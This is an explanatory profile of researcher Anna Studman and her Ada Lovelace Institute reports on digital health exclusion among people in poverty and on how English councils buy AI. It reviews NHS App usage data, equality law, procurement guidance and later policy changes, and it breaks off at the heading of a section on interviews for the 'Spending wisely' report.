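# Anna Studman: career and research on digital health and public sector AI procurement

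## From consumer health research to the Ada Lovelace Institute

Anna Studman researches technology in British public services, mainly in healthcare and local government. In November 2025, the staff page of the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent UK research body that studies how data and AI affect people and society, listed her as a Senior Researcher. She was lead author of two of the institute's reports and second author of a third. *Access denied?* (2023) examines how people living in poverty experience digital health services. The other two are about procurement, or how public bodies buy what they need. *Buying AI* (2024) reviews the official guidance on AI available to English councils, and *Spending wisely* (2024), by Mavis Machirori and Studman, draws on interviews with people involved in procurement.

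### Career

Studman's background is in journalism and research. Before joining the Ada Lovelace Institute, she was Senior Health Researcher/Writer at Which?, a British consumer group. According to her institute profile, she helped shape the group's consumer-facing response to the COVID-19 pandemic and led investigations into health inequalities. She also co-ordinated an organisation-wide strategy on protecting consumers' data.

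The profile is only a few lines long, without dates or the names of the investigations, so it is hard to judge from it how large the work was or how much of it was hers. Unequal access to care and unease about who sees personal data, both subjects of that earlier work, are also central to *Access denied?*, the first report at the institute to credit her as lead author.

The institute describes her current field as the impact of data-driven systems and AI on healthcare, along with the wider social effects of changes in health technology. In its health research, the institute defines a "data-driven health system" as one that collects and analyses data about people in order to present health information in a new way, make a prediction or reach some other result. Examples include an algorithm that estimates which patients are likely to end up in hospital and the government's pandemic dashboard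 of COVID-19 figures. Patients rarely deal with such systems directly. Instead, they use apps to order prescriptions, fill in online forms to get a GP appointment or speak to a doctor by video call, all of which the institute calls "digital health services".

Given that description, it is a little surprising that two of the three reports on her profile are about councils. The profile gives no reason for the move, but the Ada Lovelace Institute's own work suggests one. *Buying AI* describes procurement as a recurring theme in earlier research on digital care in the NHS, data analytics in local government and AI in schools. The institute's 2023 policy briefing *Access denied?*, which has no named author and accompanied a report of the same name, urged commissioners and buyers of digital health services to decide at the outset how they would measure success, and to count reducing inequalities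 as part of it. A year later, *Buying AI* made much the same recommendation to councils.

The profile does not give her education, the date she joined or her team. The newest publication it lists is *Spending wisely*, from October 2024. Public sources do not confirm that she still held the post in late 2026.

### The institute and its funding

The Nuffield Foundation, an independent charitable trust that funds research on education, welfare and justice, set up the Ada Lovelace Institute in 2018 and funds it. The foundation's page *Ada Lovelace Institute (Ada)* lists eight founding partners. Four are research bodies or learned societies: the Alan Turing Institute, the Royal Society, the British Academy and the Royal Statistical Society. The others are the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, the health research funder the Wellcome Trust, the philanthropic organisation Luminate and the British technology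 trade association techUK.

The Ada Lovelace Institute's stated mission is to ensure that data and AI "work for people and society". Its *Strategy 2025-28* (2025) describes the institute as independent of both government and the technology industry. Independence matters particularly for the procurement papers, because they criticise both official guidance and the bargaining power of suppliers. A trade association was among the institute's founding partners, which does not contradict the claim of independence but is relevant to it.

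The Ada Lovelace Institute publishes research, brings people together and tries to persuade policymakers. It is not a regulator and cannot oblige a council or a company to do anything. In its strategy, the institute says it has influenced the governance of biometrics (technologies such as facial recognition), the design of COVID-19 contact-tracing apps and vaccine passports, and the European Union's AI Act. The strategy offers no evidence for how much difference it made in each case.

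Some of the institute's projects have outside partners. *Access denied?* came out of a programme it ran from 2020 to 2023 with the Health Foundation, a charity that works to improve health and healthcare in the UK. The programme also produced a public attitudes survey and a study of how health data passes from patients to planners. The Health Foundation itself commissioned a test of a Scottish algorithm that predicts emergency hospital admissions.

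In *Our work*, the Ada Lovelace Institute sorts its research into four domains. Three cover emerging technology and industry practice, law and policy, and public participation. All three of Studman's reports are labelled with the fourth, Society, Justice and Public Services, which aims to shape how "political choices and public services will be designed in the information age". For example, the institute's profile of Matt Davies, its Economic and Social Policy Lead, says he works in this domain on how public policy, services and institutions might have to change once AI is in wide use.

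Imogen Parker is the Associate Director for the domain. She previously ran the Nuffield Foundation's programmes on justice, rights and digital society and, according to her Ada Lovelace Institute profile, worked with the founding partners to create the institute. She also contributed to *Buying AI*.

Studman's work on digital health and public sector AI procurement fits the Ada Lovelace Institute's current strategy, which has four objectives. The second is to gather evidence on AI in the public sector and shape its use there, with health and care, education, justice and welfare as priorities. Procurement comes under the third, which is about managing the risks of AI. As part of that objective, the institute proposes to study what incentives buyers, investors and those who check AI products have to limit the risks.

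### How councils buy technology, and other background

A council buying new software first works out what it needs, then invites companies to bid. Suppliers may have to fill in a questionnaire that shows whether they are fit to compete. Those that pass submit a tender, often with a statement of how they would carry out the work. The council compares the bids, signs a contract with the winner and afterwards checks that the company delivers what it promised. It does not have to take the cheapest offer. Under the Public Services (Social Value) Act 2012, it must consider the economic, social and environmental benefits a service contract could bring, and whether to consult anyone about them before the buying starts.

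Machirori and Studman's idea of a procurement team includes people who are not procurement specialists, such as commissioners (the officials who decide what a service should provide), data engineers and equality staff. They cover only the purchase of AI to meet a local need, which excludes tools that a council builds for itself and AI features that a supplier adds to software already in use. Leaving out these added features is a real limit, because a council can acquire AI that way without running a competition for it.

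Private companies supply most of the AI that councils use, so the institute treats procurement as the most useful time for a council to ask questions, while the company still wants the contract.

At that point a council must consider, among other things, the Public Sector Equality Duty, which comes from the Equality Act 2010 and applies in England, Scotland and Wales. In everything it does, a public body must have "due regard" to the need to end unlawful discrimination, advance equality of opportunity and foster good relations between different groups, which the Act protects by characteristics such as age, disability, race, religion and sex. "Due regard" means that the council must properly consider the effect on these groups before it decides. The duty does not dictate the decision, although other parts of the Act forbid discrimination outright.

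The duty can affect a purchase in practical ways. *Buying AI* cites advice from the Equality and Human Rights Commission, which enforces the Act, that a contract could require the supplier to increase the use of a service each year among groups who had rarely used it. For AI purchases, the Local Government Association, which represents councils, has a guide called *Responsibly buying AI*, with questions for staff to work through before the purchase and during the contract. The association found that staff needed more help questioning AI companies about their products and writing contract clauses that would let them track what a system does.

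Poverty is not a protected characteristic under the Act. The duty also does not explicitly require public bodies to consider whether people can get online, as the charity Good Things Foundation notes in *Mitigating risks of digital exclusion in health systems*. A person who cannot afford broadband therefore benefits from the duty only indirectly, for example where a move to online services would also be harder on older or disabled people.

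"Digital exclusion" is the usual name for that person's situation. *Access denied?* defines it as being unable to engage with digital technologies and so missing their benefits. Possible reasons include cost, a lack of skills, a disability that the technology does not accommodate, and a lack of motivation to use it. People who were once online can also become excluded. The report cites May 2023 research by the charity Citizens Advice, which found that a million people had cancelled their broadband in the previous year because of the cost. People on Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, were more than six times as likely to have done so as people who did not receive it.

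Exclusion also has a less visible effect, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's briefing. People who do not use a digital service are missing from the data it collects. If designers use that data to plan the next service, they plan it around people who could already use the last one. The briefing gives the example of people with incomes below £19,000, who are less likely to use digital services and so less likely to appear in the data.

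The last term, "foundation model", refers to a general AI model that can serve many purposes, such as writing text, altering images or producing audio. *Buying AI* gives GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini 1 as examples, all of which newer models have since replaced. Developers train such a model on a very large amount of data, and other companies can then build products on top of it. A council that buys a chatbot may therefore be dealing with a supplier that did not make the underlying model.

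Much of what councils already use is older and simpler. The procurement papers call these tools "data-driven systems", a term that covers data analytics, predictive analytics and algorithms in general. North Tyneside Council, for instance, used a predictive system to check benefit claims, and it wrongly marked some low-risk claims as high-risk. The council has since stopped using it. *Buying AI* cites this case to argue that simple systems can do harm too, and that more complex ones will be harder to oversee. It can be fairly easy to follow how a system produces a risk score, but it is much harder to follow how a chatbot that runs on a large language model (a model trained on text) produces an answer. Foundation models can also behave in unpredictable and even contradictory ways.

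### Credited reports

Of the three reports, only *Spending wisely* lists Studman on the title page, after Machirori, whom the Ada Lovelace Institute called the lead author in a press release. The other two credit her in the acknowledgements. The preferred citation for *Access denied?* lists the institute as the sole author.

Being lead author does not necessarily mean that Studman designed the research. Kira Allman designed the research for *Access denied?* and built the relationship with the APLE Collective, a network of people with experience of poverty whose members carried out the interviews. Aidan Peppin helped to analyse them. The clearest statement in Studman's own name is in the Ada Lovelace Institute's press release for *Buying AI*, titled *Local government needs better support for responsible procurement of AI* (2024), which quotes her as a Senior Researcher and the paper's lead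 author.

- September 2023: *Access denied?* Lead author Anna Studman, with substantial contributions by Andrew Strait, Mai Stafford and Mavis Machirori.
- September 2024 (published on 1 October): *Buying AI*. Lead author Anna Studman, with input from Hannah Claus, Mavis Machirori and Imogen Parker.
- October 2024: *Spending wisely*. Mavis Machirori (lead author) and Anna Studman.

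## 2023: how people in poverty experience digital health services

For *Access denied?*, people with experience of poverty interviewed others in their communities about getting healthcare while much of it was moving online. Many interviewees said apps and online forms had made it harder to see a doctor, although some preferred them.

Studman was the lead author. Two researchers at the Ada Lovelace Institute analysed the interview transcripts, but it is not clear whether she was one of them.

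### The earlier studies

*Access denied?* was the last of three reports from the Ada Lovelace Institute's partnership with the Health Foundation. The polling company Survation telephoned 2,023 adults in early 2021 for the institute's *The data divide* (2021) and found that 19% had no smartphone and 14% had no broadband. People on low incomes, disabled people and those whose health put them at most risk from COVID-19 were among the most likely to lack these. Equipment was only part of the problem, since 52% of respondents had never heard of online medical appointments. The survey probably understated how many people were offline, because it could only reach those with a phone.

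The Ada Lovelace Institute's *A knotted pipeline* (2022) drew on discussions with 36 people who built, commissioned, used or studied health data systems. It found that they often understood health inequalities poorly and that nobody was clearly responsible for dealing with those inequalities. The "knots" are the points where data goes wrong on its way from patients to planners, for example because records are out of date or leave out some groups. Mavis Machirori was the lead author, and Studman was one of three colleagues credited with substantive contributions, so her work on the partnership began before *Access denied?*.

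One local public health team in that study had combined about 30 databases, including records of housing, benefits and utilities, to score how vulnerable residents were. The team planned to try the score on hospital waiting lists. Its members thought work on inequality had to start with individuals, because national averages hid too much. *Access denied?* also starts with individuals, but is based on asking the patients themselves.

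### Peer research

In peer research, members of the community under study help design the research and then carry out the interviews. The Ada Lovelace Institute recruited its peer researchers through the APLE Collective. Seventeen members of the network showed interest and six stayed to the end of the interviews: two from Glasgow, two from Stoke-on-Trent, one from London and one from Teesside. All six had also had a long-term health problem. The institute paid them for their time and covered their travel.

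Training began in York in March 2022 and continued in Guildford, Glasgow and online. The peer researchers practised taking notes, asking for consent and recording a conversation. Brian Scott (2022), one of the participants, recalled in his blog post *Ada Lovelace Foundation Digital Health Inequalities* that the second workshop dealt with asking open questions and putting people at ease, so that an interview felt more like a conversation. The group and the institute's staff wrote the interview guide together, with instructions that interviewers did not have to ask every question and should follow the subjects people wanted to talk about.

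The peer researchers also changed the study's focus. The Ada Lovelace Institute had planned to ask about data-driven systems, which work mostly out of patients' sight. In the workshops, it became clear that interviewees might not recognise the term, and that GP apps, online forms and text messages from the surgery affected the peer researchers most. The report therefore concentrates on those.

Most of the interviews took place between August and October 2022, in person or by phone. The peer researchers invited friends, relatives, neighbours and colleagues, and spoke to 26 people aged 25 to 77. There were 25 interviews because two people were interviewed together, although parts of the report give the number as 26. The recordings total 21 hours.

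The institute had hoped that the peer researchers, who had done the interviews, would also analyse the transcripts, but it could not find a way to do this without breaching interviewees' confidentiality. Its own staff picked out the main themes and then discussed them with the peer researchers in January and May 2023, which allowed them to correct and add to the findings.

With this method, people may speak more freely because they know the interviewer, who lives nearby and has had similar troubles. The institute also hoped to hear about everyday problems that an outsider would not think to ask about. The drawback is that everyone interviewed came from the social circles of six people. The two peer researchers from Stoke-on-Trent conducted ten of the 25 interviews.

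There was also little ethnic diversity, which the Ada Lovelace Institute calls a serious limitation. Migrants and asylum seekers had joined some of the early workshops but could not carry on, partly because of the project's timing. The report's table of interviewees lists one man as Asian Pakistani and everyone else as white, British or Scottish, apart from a few people whose ethnicity is left blank. The institute does not claim that the group represents the wider population. The interviews are evidence of how a service can fail someone, but not of how common any problem is.

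### Access to care

One interviewee had twice filled in an e-consult, an online form for describing a health problem to a GP surgery. Both times it ended with advice to see a doctor, but the interviewee had only used the form because it was so hard to see one. Other people filling in forms could not find an answer that fitted them.

Cost was also a barrier. One person could not afford mobile data every month, and some people had too little data or credit for a remote appointment. The Ada Lovelace Institute also heard concerns that homeless people may be unable to register for a digital service without a fixed address or photo identification.

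Some of those who did get a remote appointment doubted that the doctor could judge their condition properly. One interviewee said a doctor had asked for photographs of a man's hands over WhatsApp instead of seeing him. The diagnosis was apparently scabies, but the interviewee thought this was wrong because they had touched his hands without catching anything. The study did not check such accounts against medical records.

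Even a small obstacle can put people off. One interviewee who hated technology tended "not to bother" if there was no receptionist to speak to on the phone. The institute is concerned that people like this will get treatment late or not at all, so an awkward form could widen a gap in health. This is plausible, but the study did not measure anyone's health.

For other people, the same services were a clear improvement. One interviewee with a full-time job liked being able to take 20 minutes out of work for a call with the doctor instead of travelling to the surgery. Another ordered repeat prescriptions online and collected them from the pharmacy without contacting the surgery. Some people who had limited mobility or were anxious about seeing a GP in person also told the institute that they found the apps helpful.

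The difference seems to depend on the task as well as the person. The interviewee who was pleased with online prescriptions also warned against relying on technology alone, because some older people would never get used to it and patients need human contact. The report therefore suggests automating simple administration so that doctors have more time for patients. It also says a non-digital option should always be available for people who need one or when something goes wrong. The Ada Lovelace Institute's accompanying policy briefing goes further and says the NHS must offer one to all patients, so that nobody has to show they need it.

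### Health data

Interviewees complained that too many people could see their health data, and that the right people could not. One interviewee worked with people who had both addictions and mental health problems. Their records were scattered across services, so they had to repeat painful histories to one professional after another. The same interviewee suspected that the NHS let large companies use patients' data for their own purposes.

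These two complaints are compatible, since a patient may want every doctor who treats them to see the full record and nobody else to see any of it. Another interviewee worried that the Department for Work and Pensions, which runs the benefits system, could get health data without permission, but had heard so many stories that it was hard to tell which were true. For someone on benefits, this is a worry about income as well as privacy.

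Better sharing would not solve everything, because some important information is never recorded. One interviewee's notes showed that they were overweight and almost diabetic. The notes did not mention that they had gained the weight while concentrating on staying off drugs or alcohol, because they had never used an addiction service. The interviewee found the repeated reminders about weight unhelpful, particularly as no support came with them.

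The Ada Lovelace Institute says more research is needed on how to join up records while keeping them confidential. It places the responsibility for earning patients' trust on the NHS and its private partners, who could, for instance, set up citizens' advisory groups for new data projects. As a warning, it cites a plan to collect patient data from GP practices in England. Millions of people opted out after too little public consultation, and the scheme was put on hold.

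### The state of the NHS

The shortage of money and staff in the NHS came up in nearly every interview. People who could not get an appointment tended to see a new app as a way to cut costs, whatever its designers intended.

Access to digital services also depended a lot on where people lived. One interviewee had the NHS App, which lets patients book appointments, order prescriptions and view records, but their surgery had not switched on booking, so they had to phone at half past eight in the morning and wait on hold. Another could not try an NHS sleep app because it was not available in their postcode. Elsewhere, a housing department had given families without internet access an iPad and a year's free connection.

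GP practices in poorer areas tend to have less money and fewer staff than their patients need. The Ada Lovelace Institute expects digital services to follow the same pattern, because short-staffed practices have little time to show patients how an app works. It therefore recommends long-term funding for councils to provide devices, data plans and training. It also wants designers to consult the people most likely to be left out.

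In the Health Foundation's *Putting people at the heart of data-driven health systems to address inequalities* (2023), Josh Keith and Mai Stafford, who had contributed to *Access denied?*, accepted that consultation takes time and money that small organisations may not have. They asked what central support could be provided.

### Larger studies of the NHS App

Studies with far more patients suggest a large link between poverty and low use of digital services. The University of Exeter's *Urgent work needed to tackle “substantial” digital health inequality, study recommends* summarises a 2023 analysis of 6,356 GP practices in England. The researchers estimated that deprivation was associated with 4.27 million patients not having the NHS App. More than 37 million people, or 67.9% of the population, had activated the app by October 2022.

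The 4.27 million figure is an estimate from a statistical model of whole practices, not a count of people whom poverty kept off the app. The data could not show why any particular patient had not signed up. Joe Zhang, one of the researchers, did not think the finding was necessarily a reason to slow down, because digital services might save money that the NHS could spend on the people they exclude.

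KC and Laverty (2024), in *Differences in Use of a Patient Portal Across Sociodemographic Groups*, looked at what people did with the app. They and their colleagues used weekly figures from 6,386 practices in England between March 2020 and June 2022, and adjusted for differences such as patients' age, ethnicity and long-term health needs. Compared with the least deprived fifth of practices, the most deprived fifth had:

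- 34% fewer registrations
- 34.9% fewer log-ins
- 39.7% fewer appointments booked
- 32.3% fewer views of medical records
- 9.9% fewer prescriptions ordered.

The gap is by far the smallest for prescriptions, a task one of the institute's interviewees had found very easy. Larger practices had 73.4% more appointments booked through the app than the smallest ones, which fits the complaint that booking depended on the surgery. The gap in log-ins between rich and poor areas had narrowed by late 2024 but not closed.

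KC and Laverty found that practices with the highest share of white patients had more than twice as many prescriptions ordered through the app as those with the lowest share. The interviews in *Access denied?* do almost nothing to explain this difference because they included so few people from ethnic minorities. KC and Laverty's figures also don't cover Scotland, where six of the interviews took place.

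There is less good evidence on whether digital services leave poorer patients with worse care. Connolly, Costa-Font and Srivastava (2025), in *Did COVID-19 reduce the digital divide?*, found 17 relevant UK studies, of which only five looked at poorer people. They judged the results negative in three of those five. For older people, they judged the results negative in four of 16 studies, and in some cases remote care had made access easier.

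One of the five studies is relevant to the worry about diagnosis from photographs. In an urgent eye service in Oxford, 27% of patients treated remotely did not have their problem resolved, compared with 6.3% of those seen in person. The two groups may have differed in other ways, so remote care may not explain the whole gap.

### The app as the main way in

NHS officials were using the phrase "digital front door" in 2022. The Ada Lovelace Institute responded in *Access denied?* that, for many interviewees, digital services were more like a brick wall. The government plans to make the NHS App the "digital front door" to healthcare by 2028.

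The plan has revived the argument. In *Keeping the digital front door to healthcare open to everyone*, an article for the charity Good Things Foundation, Muscat-Sharp (2026) returns to the principle that nobody should be denied medical help for "lack of means" and asks what that should cover now that healthcare is becoming digital.

Some people would struggle to use digital health services even with a phone and a data plan. Latest Health News' *Accessible healthcare in a digital NHS* (2026), an item in a health library's bulletin, summarises a report by a group of MPs and peers on the difficulties blind and partially sighted people have with the app. Only 3.1% of respondents to the group's survey rated the app fully accessible, and 53% said it was not accessible or only slightly so. *Access denied?* contains little about this kind of barrier.

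The app is also about to take on the harder task of triaging patients. Stan (2026), in *NHS App gets AI triage in GBP 10bn tech overhaul*, reported in July that AI in the app would direct patients to a GP, a pharmacy or an emergency department, and would reach 200,000 people in its first year. Health leaders questioned the evidence for it. The e-consult form was also meant to sort patients, and its failure left one of the institute's interviewees repeating the same steps without getting anywhere.

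The closest recent counterpart to *Access denied?* is *Fair Access to Healthcare in a Digital World* (2026), for which the think tank Demos heard from Londoners at high risk of both digital exclusion and poor health. According to a summary in Latest Health News, about 270,000 Londoners have no internet access and two million more make limited use of digital services. Demos wants a more accessible app and, as the institute recommended in 2023, another way for patients who cannot use digital services to reach their doctors.

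## 2024: what official guidance tells councils about buying AI

For *Buying AI*, researchers at the Ada Lovelace Institute read 16 laws, guides and policy papers relevant to councils buying AI systems. They concluded that councils had plenty of guidance but no clear, complete account of how to buy AI in the public interest.

In the Ada Lovelace Institute's press release, Studman called procurement a "vital opportunity" for councils to question suppliers about how their technology might affect society. She said buyers needed clearer guidance, clear responsibilities and "enforceable redress", meaning a way to hold a supplier to account when a system goes wrong. She also warned that systems that are discriminatory, harmful or simply ineffective can seriously damage public trust.

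Much of the statement repeats the paper almost word for word. It shows that she publicly supported the paper's argument, but not whether her own views differ from the institute's.

### The 16 documents

The researchers chose the documents with help from people in central and local government:

- AI and data ethics: the UK Government's *Guidelines for AI procurement* (2020); *A guide to using artificial intelligence in the public sector*, by the Government Digital Service and Office for Artificial Intelligence, with three companion guides; the Data Ethics Framework; and the Conservative government's 2023 white paper on regulating AI
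- Data protection: the UK General Data Protection Regulation (UK GDPR) and guidance on AI from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator
- Equality: the Public Sector Equality Duty and two guides from the Equality and Human Rights Commission
- Buying and social value: a summary of the Procurement Act 2023, the Public Services (Social Value) Act 2012, a Cabinet Office note on the 2012 Act, and the Local Government Association's social value toolkit for district councils.

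In these documents, the researchers found more than 50 terms about making technology benefit people and society. Fourteen related to fairness and eight to transparency. They grouped the terms under five themes (fairness and inequality, transparency, public engagement, public benefit or social value, and impact assessments) and compared the documents' content on each.

The same word can carry different obligations under different laws, which is stronger evidence of confusion than the counts. Fairness under UK GDPR concerns how an organisation handles personal data, while under the equality duty it concerns how a decision affects the groups that the Equality Act protects. The counts alone are weak evidence, because laws with different purposes will naturally use different words.

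The meaning of transparency also varies. In procurement law it mostly means an open competition, while in guidance on AI it means being able to explain what a system does, so a council could run an open competition and still buy a system that nobody can explain. Under the equality duty, it means that a council has to publish information about how it has complied.

The advice on consulting the public is thinner. The Social Value Act only requires councils to consider it, and official guidance says consultation may matter less for "back office" services, a term with no clear definition. Software that summarises social workers' case notes might well count as back office, but the Ada Lovelace Institute points out that it could affect decisions about the people in those notes.

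The choice of documents has some weaknesses. *Guidelines for AI procurement* is the closest to the subject, but the UK Government wrote it for central government departments and left its use optional for other public bodies. The list also omits the Generative AI Framework of January 2024, which the UK Government (2025) expanded into its *Artificial Intelligence Playbook*. Apart from the white paper, all the AI and data ethics documents on the list date from 2019 or 2020, before ChatGPT existed.

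### The *Bridges* case

A council cannot rely on its supplier to check for discrimination. The Ada Lovelace Institute bases this on *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales*, a challenge to the police's use of live facial recognition on crowds. In 2020, the Court of Appeal held that the force had breached the Public Sector Equality Duty, because it was not entitled to rely on the manufacturer's assessment that the software was fair. The manufacturer had not given the force access to the software's training data, so the police could not check for bias by race or sex.

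The same duty applies to councils, which have to assess the system even though the supplier may refuse to share the information they need. Their best chance of getting that information is before they sign the contract.

The existing guidance is better on this point than the institute's overall verdict suggests. The Equality and Human Rights Commission's guide *Buying better outcomes* has a worked example of a police force that wants facial recognition. The force researches the risks, then uses the contract specification to require the supplier to provide live monitoring and show that the system is as accurate for women and ethnic minorities as for white men.

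The institute found that the guidance lacked advice on how to get a reluctant supplier to co-operate, or how to hold it to account later. One suggestion, from the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American research and campaign group, is for contracts to require tests for common faults, such as unrepresentative training data, unreliable results in new settings and a loss of accuracy over time.

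### Social value

Councils must consider the wider benefits a services contract could bring, but some of the benefits suppliers offer are unrelated to what they are selling. The Local Government Association's toolkit scores these offers using a standard list of measures, the National TOMs. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute, a supplier can score points by donating to community projects, giving talks in schools or offering work placements to long-term unemployed people.

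These may all be worth having, but a company could earn marks for them while selling the council a system that works badly for residents. The toolkit recommends that social value make up 10% to 20% of the assessment, enough to decide a close competition.

Part of the problem is that the toolkit's definition of social value seems to exclude the effects of the technology. It defines social value as the additional benefit of a purchase "over and above" the goods, services and outcomes the council is paying for. The institute would expand the definition to include those effects. A supplier could then get credit for software that makes a council's advice service more accessible, or that finds groups of people getting a worse service than others.

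This is fairly close to official policy. In its note on the Social Value Act, the Cabinet Office told authorities to consider only matters relevant to what they were buying. The UK Government repeated the point for AI in 2020, saying that public benefit goals had to relate to the purchase and could not be "generic in nature". A talk at a school seems unlikely to meet that test when the purchase is a system for checking benefit claims.

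A technology's own effects are harder to measure than the number of school talks, partly because they can change after the purchase. The institute gives the example of remote monitoring that predicts whether an older person is likely to fall. A council might reasonably count the monitoring as social value when buying it, and later find that staff are using it to watch people too closely.

### AI added to existing software

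A council can only ask these questions if it knows it is buying AI. But suppliers "slipstream" AI into products that councils already have, as the Ada Lovelace Institute puts it. For example, councils that use Microsoft software may now be using Copilot, an assistant that runs on a large language model. Without a new purchase, there may be no obvious moment to ask what the assistant does with residents' data.

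The paper has no figures on how often this happens. Its source for the Copilot example is a blog post about a meeting held by the London Office of Technology and Innovation, which works with London councils. Interest in such tools was high in central government. The UK Government's *Artificial intelligence resources for the public sector* describes a trial of Copilot in late 2024 with 20,000 employees from 12 organisations, though they received it as part of a planned experiment rather than through an update.

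The institute suggests that councils audit the AI they use. One of the 2019 guides recommends a central record of where AI is in use, what it is for, who is involved, how staff check it and which other teams rely on it. This would help a council find tools it had not knowingly bought, but only after they were already in use.

Official guidance had partly addressed the problem. In 2020, the UK Government noted that suppliers could add AI to systems already in use, and advised buyers to include suitable contract terms when a supplier planned to use AI in a product that was not mainly about AI. The Local Government Association is more direct in its 2025 guide, advising councils to consider equality and data protection again whenever an upgrade, new feature or contract change introduces AI.

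### Foundation models

Copilot also runs on foundation models, which makes products like it particularly hard for a public body to assess. On this subject, the Ada Lovelace Institute relies mainly on its earlier work. Matt Davies and Elliot Jones wrote its 2023 policy briefing *Foundation models in the public sector*, and Jones wrote an evidence review with the same title.

Davies and Jones expected public bodies to find these models "challenging" to procure. One reason was that the public sector could become too dependent on private providers. Another was that companies develop applications for a wide range of private clients, whose needs may differ from those of public bodies. A council has to be able to explain an important decision about someone's welfare or education, and a product made for the general market may not make that possible.

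*Buying AI* adds that transparency is harder with these models because developers train them on so much data and people can use them for so many tasks. Impact assessments are harder too. The 2020 guidelines already recommended starting an assessment early and returning to it, since a buyer cannot complete one without knowing the system's specification. With generative AI, the results may also change as people use the system.

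These are reasonable expectations, but the paper has no example of a council that bought a foundation model and ran into them.

### Failed systems

The examples of actual failures are older. Both the paper and Imogen Parker's statement in the Ada Lovelace Institute's press release mention Horizon, the Post Office accounting software whose faults led to the wrongful prosecution of hundreds of people who ran post offices. Horizon is relevant, though it was not AI and no council bought it, because a public body trusted a supplier's system for years while the people using it insisted it was wrong.

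The Ada Lovelace Institute cites North Tyneside's abandoned benefits system and Hackney's Early Help Profiling System, which profiled families. Hackney dropped its system because it "did not deliver expected benefits". The institute also cites the Metropolitan Police's Gangs Violence Matrix, a database that critics said over-represented young Black men.

The institute blames poor data and the design of the algorithms for the harm in these cases. That explanation fits North Tyneside's wrong risk ratings better than Hackney's case, where the stated reason was that the system was not useful enough. The paper does not examine how any of these organisations acquired their systems, so the cases do not show that clearer procurement guidance would have prevented the failures.

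### Recommendations

The Ada Lovelace Institute mainly wanted central government to make the guidance more coherent and to separate legal duties from good practice. It also recommended:

- agreed definitions of terms such as "AI" and "fairness"
- an algorithmic impact assessment for councils, which the Crown Commercial Service, a central government buying agency, could design and pilot
- wider use of the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a standard way for public bodies to publish how and why they use algorithms in decisions
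- clearer advice on when to consult the public
- training for council staff in using and auditing AI.

The institute warns that too many kinds of impact assessment could overload councils, yet it recommends adding another. It says a single algorithmic assessment could bring the existing advice together, but this would save work only if councils could stop doing some of the other assessments.

Money is another difficulty. The paper cites a Local Government Association survey in which almost one in five councils thought it fairly or very likely that they would have to declare effective bankruptcy that year or the next. The institute accepts that this makes careful procurement hard, but argues that a failed system also has a cost.

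Studman's call for enforceable redress has the least detail. The paper argues for regulation that would make suppliers act when something goes wrong, and suggests that ministers could turn guidance such as the Data Ethics Framework into law. It does not specify who would enforce these rules or what a council could claim.

A spokesperson for the Local Government Association, which represents councils, was "broadly supportive" of the findings, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Local authorities being left without adequate support to procure AI*. The spokesperson also wanted more competition, so that a few global companies would not dominate the market even further.

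### New guidance since 2024

By late 2026, the government had replaced at least one of the 16 documents. The Data Ethics Framework became the Data and AI Ethics Framework in December 2025. According to Data in Government's *Building trust in data and AI* (2025), the new version explicitly covers AI and algorithms and comes with a self-assessment tool. It keeps the original principles of fairness, accountability and transparency, and adds privacy, safety, environmental sustainability and the effect on society.

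The Procurement Act took effect in February 2025. The main data protection changes in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 followed in February 2026, as the law firm Slaughter and May noted in *ICO updates on plans for supporting economic growth*. The ICO was working on a statutory code of practice for AI and automated decisions. In June, Lepper (2026) reported in *Information watchdog to publish guidance for councils on procuring AI* that the ICO had promised advice on the data protection checks public bodies should make when buying off-the-shelf AI tools.

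In July 2026, public bodies were still instructed to follow the UK Government's 2019 guide *Understanding artificial intelligence*.

The AI Playbook, from February 2025, is the main addition. It partly addresses the complaint about definitions, because the UK Government adopted the definition used by OECD countries, in which an AI system "infers" from its input how to produce results. One of the 2019 guides had stated that AI "cannot infer".

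The Playbook also has a checklist for buyers, who should start with the problem they want to solve, plan how to avoid dependence on one supplier and consider what liabilities they can accept. For more detail, they have to go to six other documents, the first of which is the 2020 guidelines. In *Guidance for AI adoption*, the Government Digital Service planned to update the section in April 2026, but in August the section still listed the 2020 guidelines.

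Officials had reached much the same conclusion as the institute by then. In *Developing frameworks and tools to support responsible data and AI use* (2025), the Government Digital Service acknowledged that the amount of guidance and the lack of signposting made it hard for teams to know what to follow. It set up an online hub that collects the documents and makes them easier to find, but councils still have to work out how they relate to each other.

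Some of the stronger transparency measures are optional for councils. The Playbook only encourages them to use the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, which is compulsory for central government departments. The UK Government's *PPN 017*, a policy note on finding out how suppliers use AI, applies to central government, but other public buyers can choose to follow it.

The Local Government Association's April 2025 guide is probably the best answer to the complaint so far. The association wrote it specifically for councils, with the equality and data protection regulators, among others. The guide has separate questions for commissioners, procurement officers, bid assessors and contract managers. It suggests combining the data protection and equality assessments, provided the result meets both sets of legal requirements, and reminds staff that they may decide not to buy. However, it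 does not specifically address ethics beyond those two areas of law.

In April 2026, the Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government (MHCLG) heard from 60 councils at drop-in sessions. MHCLG Digital's *From engagement to delivery* (2026) reports that they still found the guidance confusing, fragmented and too general for everyday decisions. They had no clear minimum standard for the ethical use of AI, and lacked the skills and training to buy it. These problems are very similar to those in *Buying AI*, though councils that come to such sessions may be the ones that most want help.

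The ministry is now paying the Local Government Association to help produce an AI playbook for councils and a single template for data protection, equality and other assessments. The template is close to what the institute proposed in 2024. None of the projects that MHCLG Digital lists would give councils a new way to make a supplier fix a faulty system.

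## 2024 to 2026: what buyers reported, the proposed taskforce and what followed

For *Spending wisely*, researchers at the Ada Lovelace Institute asked people who buy, sell and regulate AI how procurement works in practice. Machirori and Studman concluded that councils were often buying systems they could not properly assess, and called for a national taskforce to help them. There is no public record of the government setting one up by December 2026, although it has started several projects that overlap with the idea.

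Mavis Machirori, the lead author, is a Senior Researcher at the institute with a background in midwifery and a PhD in health studies from King's College London, according to BMJ Future Health's *Mavis Machirori*. The paper is dated October 2024, but the institute released it on 14 November. The acknowledgements credit Studman and Imogen Parker with "input". The press release, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *UK Government should establish a national taskforce* (2024), includes statements from Parker and Machirori but none from Studman.

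### Interviews and workshop

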